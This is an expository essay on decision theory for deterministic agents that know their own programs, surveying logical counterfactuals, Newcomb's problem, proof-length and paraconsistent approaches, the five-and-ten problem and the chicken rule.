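# Decision theory without logical counterfactuals: the alternatives, and editing a problem before reasoning about it

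## Why a deterministic agent's other options look impossible

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its possible actions. In most versions, the agent works out what would happen if it took each action, assigns a value to each result, and takes the action with the highest value. This method depends on counterfactuals, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes as conditionals concerning hypothetical possibilities. Counterfactuals cause little trouble for a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but they do for an agent that is a deterministic computer program and knows its own program. Such an agent will take exactly one action and can in principle calculate which, so to weigh any other action it seems to have to suppose something that contradicts mathematics. Some researchers have tried to make sense of such suppositions.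 Others have tried to do without them by changing the conditional, the supposed program, the facts the agent reasons from, what it knows about itself, or the model of the world in which it plans.

### A robot that reads its own program

Jessica Taylor illustrates the difficulty with a robot that studies physics, discovers that it is a robot, and learns that the program it runs, its source code, is "A". It believes that it can take either action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it simulates A on everything it had observed up to the moment of choice and, as expected, gets X. But when it chose, it thought it could take Y, and it would like to keep agreeing with its earlier self. If it could have taken Y, then there is a possible world with the same laws of physics and the same program in which it does take Y.

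That world does not survive a few lines of reasoning. Write o for the observations that the robot had made when it chose.

1. A, given o, returns X. The robot has run the program and seen this.
2. A, given o, returns Y. This is the supposition, since in the imagined world the robot still runs A and takes Y.
3. X and Y are different actions, and a deterministic program returns only one output for one input. So, by line 2, A given o does not return X.
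4. Lines 1 and 3 contradict each other.

Line 1 also holds in the imagined world, because it is the result of a computation, and a computation has the same result in every possible world, as a sum in arithmetic does. Ordinary facts about the actual world can be left out of an imagined one. Someone imagining an unbroken vase, for example, leaves out the breakage. The robot could have derived line 1 from the program and the observations alone, without watching itself act.

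In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, a rule logicians call explosion. The proof takes two more steps. Let Q be any statement. Line 1 gives "A returns X, or Q", because an "or" statement is true when either half is true. Line 3 rules out the first half, which leaves Q. Q could be "the robot that takes Y gets a fortune" or "the robot that takes Y burns out on the spot", and the same proof works for both. The robot can therefore prove any claim about what would happen if it took Y.

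Such a supposition is a logical counterfactual, which means it contradicts a fact of logic or mathematics. An example is supposing that a known program returns something other than its actual output.

Rephrasing the question as a plain "if" does not help the later robot either. Logicians have a standard reading of "if P then Q", the material conditional, on which it means no more than "P is false or Q is true". The logician Frank Veltman, in *Counterfactuals, the standard theory*, points out that a material conditional with a false first half is true whatever the second half happens to be, and that people typically utter counterfactuals when they know the first half to be false. Once the robot knows that A returns X, "if A returns Y, I get rich" and "if A returns Y, I get nothing" are both true on this reading, and neither is any use for choosing. (An agent that relies on such conditionals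 before it acts can go wrong too, and end up preferring a five-dollar bill to a ten.)

Taylor also distinguishes source code from policy. A policy is a function from everything the agent might observe to the action it would take, and source code implements a policy in a programming language. Different programs can implement the same policy, but each program implements only one. It is therefore as impossible for the same program to have a different policy as it is for it to return a different output on the same input.

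The puzzle arises even if the agent does not reason about itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, meet it while trying to define the best available action for any agent in any environment. A deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment will select exactly one action. Evaluating the others requires constructing an environment in which, as they put it, "a deterministic part of the environment does something it doesn't". They wrote that no satisfactory theory of how to do this existed.

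The survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes the problem to the agent being part of its environment. Someone playing a video game is outside the game and can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures, so the player can compare two presses by putting each into the function. An agent in the real world has no such function, because its environment contains it and its choice of action is a fact about that environment. Ordinary probability theory also fails here, because an agent that is certain it will not take an action gives that action probability zero, and calculating the expected value given that action then requires dividing by zero.

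### Newcomb's problem and five decision theories

So far, the robot could perhaps suppose only that its arm moved differently, without supposing anything about its program. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows the drawback of doing this. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent faces a transparent box A with $1,000 in it and an opaque box B that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave A behind, and she has since gone away. The agent may take both boxes or only B.

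In causal decision theory, the agent rates an action by what the action would cause and holds everything else fixed. Box B is already full with some probability p, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent takes both.

In evidential decision theory, the agent judges an action by how good it would be to learn that it had taken that action, meaning the expected value given the action. Taking only B has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes only B and leaves the $1,000.

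In Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, the agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best result. The predictor used an accurate model of the same function, so her forecast varies with the output. The totals are again $990,000 and $11,000, and the agent takes only B.

Timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010, already varied the logical output of the agent's algorithm instead of the physical movement. As Taylor describes it, the agent updates on what it knows about the world so far and then picks an action.

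An agent using updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, chooses the policy with the highest value without taking its observations into account, then does what that policy prescribes for what it has seen. Such an agent refuses to pay a blackmailer who can predict it, even after receiving the threat, because the blackmailer would not have threatened an agent with a policy of refusing.

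Evidential and functional decision theory both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for functional decision theory, the more troublesome of the two, with a case in which a lesion causes people both to love smoking and to get cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A functional agent smokes because the lesion does not contain a model of the agent's decision function, so nothing about the lesion changes when the agent supposes a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some refined versions of evidential decision theory also recommend smoking here, but those versions recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Functional decision theory therefore needs an account of which things change with the function's output and which stay the same.

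Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum if both work properly. This gives the agent good reason to suppose that its action and the forecast change together. But the agent is then imagining a change in a piece of mathematics, which makes its supposition a logical counterfactual. If a decision function returns one action on a given input, there is no possible world where it returns another on that input, just as there is none where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the theory's "main drawback" compared with causal decision theory.

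Their formulas show where the gap lies. The natural definition would be

FDT(P, x) = the action a that maximises E( V | true( FDT(P, x) = a ) ),

where P is the agent's probability distribution, x is what it has observed, V is the value of the outcome and E is the expectation. The operator "true" should take a logical sentence, which may well be false, and return the probabilities for a scenario where it holds. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it is not clear how to define such an operator. They replace it with a graph, supplied to the agent in advance, that records how changing one logical fact would change everything else. Given the graph, the agent can set the output of its decision function to each action in turn and read off the consequences. Nobody had a method for working out the graph from observation and experiment, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of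 their theory.

A deterministic agent that asks "what if my decision function had a different output?" is supposing something impossible. It could instead ask "what if I used a different decision function?", go through a list of other functions, and copy the best one. This fails in Newcomb's problem because the predictor studied the agent's real function. For the prediction to change with the imagined choice, the agent must imagine that every predictor of its real function forecasts as if that function behaved like the substitute. The agent is then supposing, once again, that its real function has a different output.

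Causal decision theory may have the same problem. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic agents in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. If the other agent cooperates with probability p, the causal agent calculates 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so it defects. The calculation includes outcomes where one agent cooperates and the other defects, which cannot occur. Yudkowsky and Soares make the point more generally, arguing that a deterministic causal agent also takes only one action and has to imagine taking others. This seems right, but showing that the rival theory has a similar problem does not solve the problem for their own.

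They are optimistic that an account of reasoning about impossibilities can be given, and describe the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is presumably a contradiction. The agent also doesn't need to reason about impossibilities in general; it only needs to know how a prediction of its action would differ if its output did. The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it looks, though, because they don't know which side of the conjecture is impossible, while Taylor's robot has run the simulation and knows which of its options are.

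Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, draws the opposite lesson from mathematical practice. Mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime in order to derive a contradiction, and they accept whatever follows along the way. If an agent following functional decision theory reasons like that, then anything would be the case if the theory recommended taking both boxes. Box B would be empty, and it would hold a million, and it would contain a round square. Schwarz adds that an agent making this supposition presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which can entail that the supposition is false, so its revised degrees of belief no longer obey the probability calculus. It is also unclear how far the change should spread, for example whether a function that had returned something else in this problem would still return what it does in a different one.

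He also wonders why the supposition has to be a mathematical falsehood. "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem" is an ordinary proposition that might be true or false, since agents of that kind are possible.

### Taylor's case, and the ways out

One of Taylor's two reasons for rejecting logical counterfactuals is that no good account of them exists. This fairly describes the literature up to her argument, and her opponents had said much the same. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic a program would break if it returned something other than what it does return, and they doubt that the question has a meaning. Still, someone might find a good account later.

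Her other reason is meant to rule that out. Reasoning about a logically incoherent world eventually reaches a contradiction, so in a sense no account could succeed. An agent might avoid the contradiction for a while by not thinking very hard, but then its view of its options depends on its ignorance. One reply to her argument pointed out that an agent that gains computing power has to stop believing in such worlds, or it will be able to prove anything. The argument is strong against anyone who keeps classical logic and lets the agent draw every consequence of its premises. It has less force against someone prepared to give up either of those, and several of the alternatives start by doing so. Some people also doubt that an agent faces any contradiction before it has decided.

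Taylor does not think refuting the idea is enough, because that doesn't tell the robot whether it could have taken Y. She offers two replacements. Under counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened, and the agent chooses using material conditionals while it is still uncertain what it will do. Under policy-dependent source code, a robot that took Y would have been running some program other than A.

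A commenter on her argument sorted the possible responses into schools of thought. One school adds the contrary supposition to everything already known and looks for a system of reasoning that tolerates the contradiction. Another, which includes computer scientist Judea Pearl's treatment of counterfactuals, avoids the contradiction by deleting or changing some premises before reasoning begins. A second participant suggested a school that isolates the hypothetical in a sandbox. The first commenter then added a school that sees no paradox in starting a simulation from any state, including one simulation for each action under consideration.

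The commenter classed both of Taylor's replacements as attempts to tolerate a contradiction, which is open to dispute. Policy-dependent source code looks much more like a change of premises. In the supposed world the robot does not run A, so line 1 of the derivation is still true but does no harm, because it describes a program the robot does not have. Counterfactual nonrealism is harder to classify, because it neither adopts a tolerant logic nor edits the premises. It keeps ordinary logic and relies on the agent not yet having worked out what it will do. The commenter granted that the distinction is thin, since a reasoning system could tolerate contradictory premises by editing them before it begins.

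## Reasoning systems that tolerate a contradictory premise

Taylor's robot knows that its program, A, returns X. The most direct way for it to think about Y is to add "A returns Y" to what it knows, delete nothing, and reason so that the contradiction doesn't spread. According to the commenter who sorted the responses to Taylor's argument into schools, such a system might draw only the sensible conclusions, reach them before the absurd ones, or give them higher scores. The commenter did not find the approach very promising, but people have worked on all of these versions, and the proposals based on proof length were developed far enough to have definite counterexamples.

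### Counting short proofs first

Explosion lets a reasoner prove anything from a contradiction, but the reasoner has to derive the contradiction first. If that takes a long proof, conclusions with much shorter proofs might still be useful. At a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the theory of agents, Scott Garrabrant conjectured along these lines that ψ is a genuine counterfactual consequence of φ if "if φ then ψ" has a much shorter proof than "if φ then not ψ".

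A later forum post, *proof length and logical counterfactuals revisited*, turns the idea into a score. Take a set of premises, which may contradict one another, and let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from them. The score of φ is

v(φ) = d(¬φ) / ( d(¬φ) + d(φ) ),

where ¬φ is the denial of φ. A score near 1 means that φ is much easier to prove than to refute. If the premises are consistent and prove φ, no refutation exists and the score is 1.

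As an invented example, suppose we add the false premise 7 × 8 = 54 to ordinary arithmetic. The only way to multiply is to add eights one at a time, so reaching the true answer of 56 takes seven lines. Every other step, including citing the premise, takes one line. The claim 7 × 8 + 1 = 55 then follows in two lines. Refuting it takes nine lines: seven to reach 56, one to get 57, and one to note that 57 is not 55. Deriving the contradiction between 56 and 54 also takes nine lines, and any claim then follows by explosion in a tenth.

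| Claim | Lines to prove | Lines to refute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 + 1 = 55 | 2 | 9 | 9/11, about 0.82 |
| 7 × 8 + 1 = 57 | 8 | 3 | 3/11, about 0.27 |
| The millionth digit of pi is 3 | 10 | 10 | 1/2 |

The false premise settles claims that have short proofs from it. Explosion has no net effect on unrelated claims, because it proves each one and its denial equally fast. If the multiplication took 998 lines instead of seven, the first claim would score 1000/1002, or about 0.998.

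The score is therefore useful only when the shortest proof of a contradiction is long. If that proof has length N, every score lies between 1/(N + 2) and (N + 1)/(N + 2). The post suggests this may be a virtue, since a mathematician could reason fairly confidently about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but could say very little about a world where 1 + 1 = 3. The score fits the history of set theory less well, because before Russell found his paradox, mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently from axioms that lead to a contradiction in a few steps. One commenter suggested measuring how much searching a particular reasoner must do to find a proof, which would explain the set theorists but would make the answers depend on who is reasoning.

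The scores also don't behave quite like probabilities. In one of the post's examples, φ scores about 2/3. If φ is split into two exclusive cases, their scores should also add up to about 2/3, but they add up to at least 6/11 + 1/4, or about 0.80. However, a commenter proved that two different payoffs for the same action, such as the robot's taking Y, cannot both score much above 2/3 as long as there is a short proof that the payoffs differ.

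### An agent that seems to control arithmetic

Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* sets it out in full. The counterexample uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. An agent gets 10 for action 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if not. It gets 5 for action 2. The agent looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that it would get 10 for action 1, takes action 1 if there is one, and otherwise takes action 2.

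Since Peano arithmetic is (as nearly everyone believes) consistent, action 1 ought to pay 10. But the axioms prove that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0:

1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and gets something other than 0.
2. Action 1 pays 0 if arithmetic is inconsistent, so arithmetic is consistent.
3. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so arithmetic proves that action 1 would pay 10. Arithmetic can also verify that the search succeeded, so it proves that the agent takes action 1.
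4. A consistent arithmetic that proves both of these things cannot also prove that action 1 would pay 0. The supposition in line 1 is therefore consistent with the axioms.
5. So the axioms together with line 1 prove their own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that. Line 1 therefore contradicts the axioms, and arithmetic proves that action 1 would pay 0.

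There is no proof of the opposite conditional, so under Garrabrant's rule the agent would get 0 by taking action 1. By the same reasoning, Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

The example also works when both conditionals have proofs and only the lengths differ. If the agent searches only for proofs up to some maximum length, the proof that action 1 pays 0 stays short, growing with the logarithm of that maximum. Arithmetic can now also prove that action 1 pays 10, because running the agent shows that it takes action 2, and a conditional with a false first half is true. But any such proof must be longer than the maximum, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

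Eisenstat locates the mistake in line 3, which starts from the action and infers what must have caused it. The inference is valid, but someone who asks what would happen if the agent took action 1 does not normally mean to change the events that led to it. Methods for causal models block this inference by cutting the links between an event and its causes, but he found no good equivalent for logic.

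*Proof length and logical counterfactuals revisited* tried to repair the conjecture with a scoring rule that adds the consistency of arithmetic as a premise, alongside the false premise that the agent takes action 1. A payoff of 10 then follows almost immediately from the definition of the problem. Proving a payoff of 0 requires proving Gödel's theorem along the way, so a payoff of 10 scores close to 1 and a payoff of 0 scores close to 0. The post conjectured that the rule would give the right answers in general for agents and problems defined in terms of provability, if the added premises were strong enough. It proposed the rule only for an outsider assessing such an agent, and made no claim about an agent that chose by these scores.

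Eisenstat then found a counterexample to a version of this rule that adds the stronger premise that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. The example uses a mathematical statement X with no short proof or disproof. Action a yields 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and action b yields 5. The agent takes a only if it finds a short proof that a would yield 10, and since it finds none, it takes b. If we add the premise that the agent takes a, it follows in a few steps that the agent found its proof, that the proof's conclusion is true, and that the payoff is 10. Eisenstat argues that there should be no comparably short proof that the payoff is 0. The rule therefore assigns 10 to a even if X is false, when a would really yield 0. The post now has a note saying that its conjecture also fails.

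One commenter at first accepted the answer of 10, reasoning that an agent that took action a would have had to find a short proof. The commenter then recognised this as the same backward inference that had defeated the original conjecture, but still considered the proof-length rule the best candidate available. Replacing every copy of the agent's program in the problem with the imagined action would avoid the inference, but it would miss a different program that depends on the same mathematical facts. Linking the two programs seems to require some reasoning back from the action to the mathematics behind it. This is a difficulty for the rule's critics, because the predictor in Newcomb's problem may well run a different program from the agent's.

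Learning mathematics causes trouble too. Mathematicians build on known theorems, which shortens later proofs. In the repaired example, the score for 10 is high only because the proof of Gödel's theorem is long. A reasoner that already has the theorem finds the contradiction much sooner, so its scores move towards 1/2 even though nothing about the decision has changed.

*Counterfactual Induction* develops proof-length scores within logical induction, a method that sets prices for mathematical statements through a simulated market of traders. It starts by giving a statement a low value if adding it to the impossible premises makes a contradiction much quicker to reach. But a statement and its denial may both be irrelevant to the contradiction, and then both get a high value. The post therefore requires the two values to add up to 1, and adds further conditions. The result is still not a probability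 distribution. Suppose that exactly one of four events must happen, and that every group of one, two or three of them has a value of about 1/2. The probabilities of the four groups of three must add up to 3, but their values add up to about 2, and a trader can exploit the difference. The post leaves open whether its five conditions can always hold together.

### Logics without explosion

Proof-length rules keep classical logic and rely on the contradiction being hard to derive. A more thorough remedy is to switch to a paraconsistent logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) defines as one in which a contradiction does not entail every statement.

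For the robot, the premises include "A returns X", "A returns Y", and the fact that Y is not X. A paraconsistent logic has to reject some part of the classical proof of explosion, often the last step, which infers Q from "A returns X, or Q" and "A does not return X". If "A returns X" can be both true and false, both of those statements can be true even when Q is false and not also true.

Rejecting this step also rules out ordinary reasoning by elimination: the money is in one of two boxes, it isn't in this one, so it is in the other. *Paraconsistent Logics*, an encyclopedia article, points out that some paraconsistent logics still make every statement provable in certain inconsistent theories. These logics have a rule called contraction, which reduces "if P, then if P then Q" to "if P then Q". The problem arises from Curry's paradox, which uses a sentence amounting to "if this sentence is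 true, then Q".

A larger problem for decisions is that the logic treats the two premises alike. Suppose the robot also knows that a program returning X earns 5 and one returning Y earns 10. If the logic still lets the robot apply these rules, it concludes both that it earns 5 and that it earns 10. This is better than concluding that it burns out on the spot, but the robot needs to know what returning Y would earn, and nothing in the logic gives "A returns Y" priority over the other premise.

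Philosophers have approached the same difficulty through the meaning of counterfactuals. They call a counterfactual with an impossible first half a counterpossible. French (2024), in *Reflection*, gives two examples: "If Sally were to square the circle, we would be surprised" and "If Sally were to square the circle, we would not be surprised." On the orthodox account, due to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, a counterfactual is true if its second half holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where its first half holds. There are no possible worlds where Sally squares the circle, so both sentences come out true. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* explains that the standard theories generally make all counterpossibles vacuously true in this way. Timothy Williamson accepts that result, while *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, by Berto, French and colleagues, defends the common-sense view that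 some counterpossibles are true and some are false.

One way to reason from a contradictory premise is to add impossible worlds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* introduces as ways things could not have been. We still evaluate a counterfactual by finding the most similar worlds where the supposition holds and checking what else holds there. In some impossible worlds A returns Y and the robot earns 10, and in others A returns Y and the robot burns out. If the worlds where it earns 10 are more similar to ours, the robot can sensibly conclude that it would earn 10 if A returned Y.

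*Counterpossible Conditionals* defends a condition called the Strangeness of Impossibility, which says that every possible world is closer to any other possible world than an impossible world is. This protects ordinary counterfactuals, because impossible worlds don't affect a counterfactual whose antecedent is true in some possible world. But the condition does not rank the impossible worlds among themselves, and the robot's choice depends on that ranking. "I take Y" is true in the possible worlds where the robot runs a different program, and these are all closer than the impossible worlds where A returns Y. Anyone who accepts the condition therefore has a reason to suppose a different program rather than a different output from A, as Taylor does in policy-dependent source code.

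### Blocking the steps back to the truth

Another approach keeps the rules of logic but forbids particular uses of them. *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, a forum sketch by Bunthut, tries to model proofs the way a causal model represents events. Every statement is a point in a network, and a line joins two statements if a single step of logic turns one into the other. Each step replaces a statement with an equivalent one, so the lines run both ways. A proof is a path from a trivially true statement to the one proved.

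To make a supposition, the reasoner chooses a minimal set of statements C that blocks every path to some conclusion e. The reasoner then forbids steps from statements provable without C to members of C or their denials, and stipulates whether each member of C is true or false. If e can now be proved and a contradiction cannot, e is a counterfactual consequence of the stipulation. If the denial of e can be proved instead, that denial is the consequence.

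C has to be a set because changing a single statement achieves nothing. In the multiplication example, a reasoner told to give up 7 × 8 = 56 could still prove its double negation, "it is not the case that 7 × 8 is not 56", and carry on as before. Bunthut calls this the rederivation problem. A system that derives the opposite of X once and then reasons correctly will soon derive X too, which produces a contradiction. Limiting each step to one premise has a similar purpose. If a step could combine two premises, one might come from the stipulation and the other from the untouched part of mathematics, and it is unclear whether the two could be kept apart. Darmani, a commenter who had met similar problems in work on programming languages, thought that a network with many-premise links would work just as well.

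Bunthut says the sketch is not workable as it stands because it gives no rule for choosing C. Suppose again that 7 × 8 is 54. If C is close to the conclusion, only this product changes, but if C is close to the axioms, multiplication itself changes. Either choice can block every route to the true answer, but the two give different answers for 8 × 7. The sketch does suggest that proof-length rules often give sensible answers because the path from the supposition to its consequence is shorter than the path from the axioms to the truth. A reasoner who stops early finds only the consequence, whereas blocking would close the longer path permanently.

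Więckowski's *Counterfactual Assumptions and Counterfactual Implications* defines proof systems for simple sentences in which the rules for assuming a statement depend on whether it is factual, as determined by a separate reference system. Formal rules can therefore track which assumptions contradict the facts, but this does not settle which other facts about a program should change when its output does.

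### Whether to trust the answers

One participant in the discussion of Taylor's argument objected that people can find ways to make a paraconsistent logic behave as expected in any scenario. Its supporters therefore need a reason to think that using it this way is right, beyond its seeming to work. The objection also applies to proof lengths and blocked derivations. Adding a premise about consistency to the proof-length rule produced the expected answer in one example, but the stronger version failed on a related example. People also don't always agree on the expected answer, as the commenter who first accepted the payoff of 10 shows.

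Eisenstat's complaint about reasoning from effects to causes provides the separate reason needed, since it does not rest only on how odd the answer looks. But it supports removing the links to an action's causes, which is closer to editing the premises than to tolerating them. Supporters could also build agents that use different rules and compare their winnings. This comparison assumes nothing incoherent, because each of these agents is possible. But it would test a rule only as a whole, and an agent can choose well while holding false beliefs about the actions it rejects.

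The same question arises for the commenter's borderline case between the schools, a reasoning engine that accepts contradictory premises and edits them before it starts reasoning. Given both 7 × 8 = 56 and 7 × 8 = 54, it might delete the true equation and whatever else implies it. The engine appears to users to tolerate contradictions, although it never reasons from one. The commenter still felt that the two schools differ in outlook.

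A reasoning engine that deletes premises to remove a contradiction needs a label showing which premise is the supposition. Suppose the premises include 7 × 8 = 56 and the supposition 7 × 8 = 54. If the engine deleted the supposition, its arithmetic would be correct, but it would answer a different question. The designer has to supply the label and a rule for how much else to delete, which are the same choices that someone editing the premises by hand would have to make.

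## Choosing by what follows logically from each action

Taylor's counterfactual nonrealism avoids these choices because it never adds a false premise. On this view, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it gets. The robot has several options only in the sense that, while deciding, it does not know which action it will take. It can use ordinary logic to work out what follows from each option and choose on that basis.

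The material conditional is more useful to this robot than to the later one, because a robot that hasn't worked out what it will do cannot establish "if I take Y, I get 10" merely from the fact that it doesn't take Y. It has to rely on what it knows about Y and its surroundings. The approach depends on the robot not knowing its choice for long enough, and most problems with the approach come from agents that learn too much too soon.

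### The highest guarantee

For each action, the agent looks for the highest u for which it can establish "if I take this action, I get at least u". It then takes the action with the highest guaranteed payoff. Taylor's *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism* applies this idea to several standard problems. Its agent believes that it runs on a particular computer, C, and therefore that C does whatever it does.

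Suppose that a $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table and the agent may take one. It reasons that if it decides to pick up the ten, C will do the same, and that if C does, it will be holding the ten a moment later. Taking the ten therefore guarantees 10. By the same reasoning, taking the five guarantees 5, so the agent takes the ten.

In Taylor's prisoner's dilemma, a second computer works the same way as C and starts in the same state. The agent gets 10 if the other computer cooperates, plus 1 if the agent itself defects. Both computers receive the same observations up to the moment of choice, so the agent can establish that if it cooperates, the other will too, and likewise if it defects. Cooperating guarantees 10 and defecting guarantees 1, so the agent cooperates. A causal decision theorist would vary C's action while holding the other computer's action fixed, and would therefore defect.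 In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes only the opaque box, because it believes the predictor filled that box if and only if the agent will take it alone.

The agent reaches these answers without imagining that any mathematics is different. Taylor considered this a major advance on timeless decision theory, which has to intervene on a logical fact even though logic has no such operation.

Proof-based updateless decision theory makes "establish" precise by requiring a formal proof. Vladimir Slepnev devised a model of it in 2011, and Soares and Fallenstein give a compact version in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. The agent lists the possible payoffs from best to worst. For each payoff in turn, it goes through its actions and checks whether Peano arithmetic proves "if I take this action, I get this payoff". It takes the first action for which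 there is a proof, or a default action if there are none.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between identical agents, the payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The agent first looks for a proof that cooperating yields 3, and then for a proof that defecting does. It finds neither, because the other agent always makes the same choice. It then tries 2, finds a proof that cooperating yields it, and cooperates. Nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are, because a proof about the payoff already accounts for them.

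The procedure depends on whether a proof exists, which no ordinary program can always determine. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they are trying to define the best choice, and a definition doesn't have to be a program anyone could run. A more practical limitation is that the procedure requires certainty about payoffs, so it is little help in environments with random events.

### The five-and-ten problem

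Choosing between the two bills becomes harder when the agent can reason about its own program. Let A be the amount that the agent takes and U the payoff it receives. In the version in *Embedded Agency*, the environment simply pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

(A=5 → U=x) and (A=10 → U=y),

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10, and the arrow is the material conditional. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

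This looks like a safe design, since taking the five really pays less. But consider the sentence

S: (A=5 → U=5) and (A=10 → U=0).

If the agent found a proof of S, it would take the five, and S would then be true. Löb's theorem turns this circular observation into an actual proof of S.

According to the theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S", it also proves S. Arithmetic can therefore prove "if S is provable, then S" only for sentences that it proves anyway, even though the statement seems to claim only that a proof of S can be trusted. The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then S", which resembles the sentence in Curry's paradox with "provable" in place of "true".

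1. Suppose that L is provable. Arithmetic can check the proof, so it also proves that L is provable.
2. From L and the fact that L is provable, arithmetic proves S.
3. By assumption, if S is provable, then S. So if L is provable, then S.
4. Line 3 is what L says, so arithmetic has now proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and S follows by line 3.

To apply the theorem to the two bills, arithmetic has to prove that S would hold if it were provable:

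1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find the proof. S gives 5 for the five and 0 for the ten, so the agent takes the five.
3. The environment pays 5, which makes "A=5 → U=5" true.
4. The agent does not take the ten, so "A=10 → U=0" has a false first half and is also true.
5. So if S is provable, then S. Everything in this argument comes from reading the two programs, which arithmetic can do.
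6. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves S. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

(A real search has a limit, so the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length, and a large enough limit.)

Everything the agent has proved is true. It does get 5, and the claim that it gets 0 if it takes the ten is true because it doesn't take the ten. This is a spurious proof, one that shows that an action has a bad result only because the agent does not take it. *Embedded Agency* stresses that more thinking or learning will not correct the error.

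Arithmetic also proves "A=10 → U=10", which follows directly from the definition of the environment. Taking the ten therefore guarantees 10, and an agent that compared the highest guarantee for each action would choose the ten. This agent takes the five because its program acts on any proof favouring the five, even when a better guarantee can be proved for the ten.

*Embedded Agency* notes that this design is slightly rigged, since the agent looks only for reasons to take the five. A fairer agent would look for any proof about both actions and follow the first one it found. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the ten here, because the correct payoffs are easy to prove. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the environment becomes harder to analyse. If we replace the environment with a complicated program that provably does the same thing, the shortest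 proof may be a spurious one that bypasses the complications.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, objects to the step from "S is provable" to "the agent takes the five". An agent that stops at the first decisive proof might find one favouring the ten before it reaches S, and it generally can't rule this out in advance. An agent that ignores everything except S avoids this problem, but its designer has built it to look for a reason to take the five, so its behaviour is not very interesting.

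The objection is correct about agents that know nothing about the order of their search. Benson-Tilsen (2014) makes the same qualification in *UDT with Known Search Order* and studies agents that do know the order. For each action, his agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order, asks an oracle whether each one provably follows from the action, and records the first that does. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

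Suppose the agent tries 0 first for the ten and 5 first for the five. If arithmetic proved that the agent doesn't take the ten, every payoff would follow from taking it, so the agent would record 0 for the ten. It would record 5 for the five, and take the five. So if it is provable that the agent doesn't take the ten, then it doesn't. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that the agent doesn't take the ten, and the agent takes the five. If the agent instead tried 10 first for the ten, a proof that it doesn't take the ten would make it record 10 and take the ten, so this argument from Löb's theorem would no longer apply.

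According to one reply to the forum post, the problem doesn't depend on any particular algorithm. The general question is what an agent should think its reasoning was in the case where it takes the five. Most algorithms have to be altered before they fail in this way, and the alteration can be instructive. This is a reasonable defence of studying the example, but it means accepting that many proof-searching agents would take the ten.

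### Playing chicken

Vladimir Nesov proposed a fix for spurious proofs called the chicken rule. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some particular action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action.

In the five-and-ten problem, S and the definition of the environment imply that the agent doesn't take the ten, because taking it would pay both 0 and 10. If S were provable, the chicken rule would make the agent take the ten, so S would be false. The argument for "if S is provable, then S" therefore fails, and Löb's theorem no longer applies.

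The agent never has to carry out its threat as long as everything provable in arithmetic is true. A proof that it won't take the ten would make it take the ten, which would make the proof's conclusion false, so no such proof exists. The agent then compares payoffs, and every conditional it finds has to come from what the action would lead to.

Soares and Fallenstein get the same effect without a separate rule by searching from the best payoff downwards. Suppose arithmetic proved that the agent doesn't take some action. It would then also prove that this action yields the best payoff on the list, so the agent would take either that action or another one that provably yields the best payoff. Taking that action would contradict the proof. If the agent takes the other one, it gets the best payoff, so the spurious proof does no harm.

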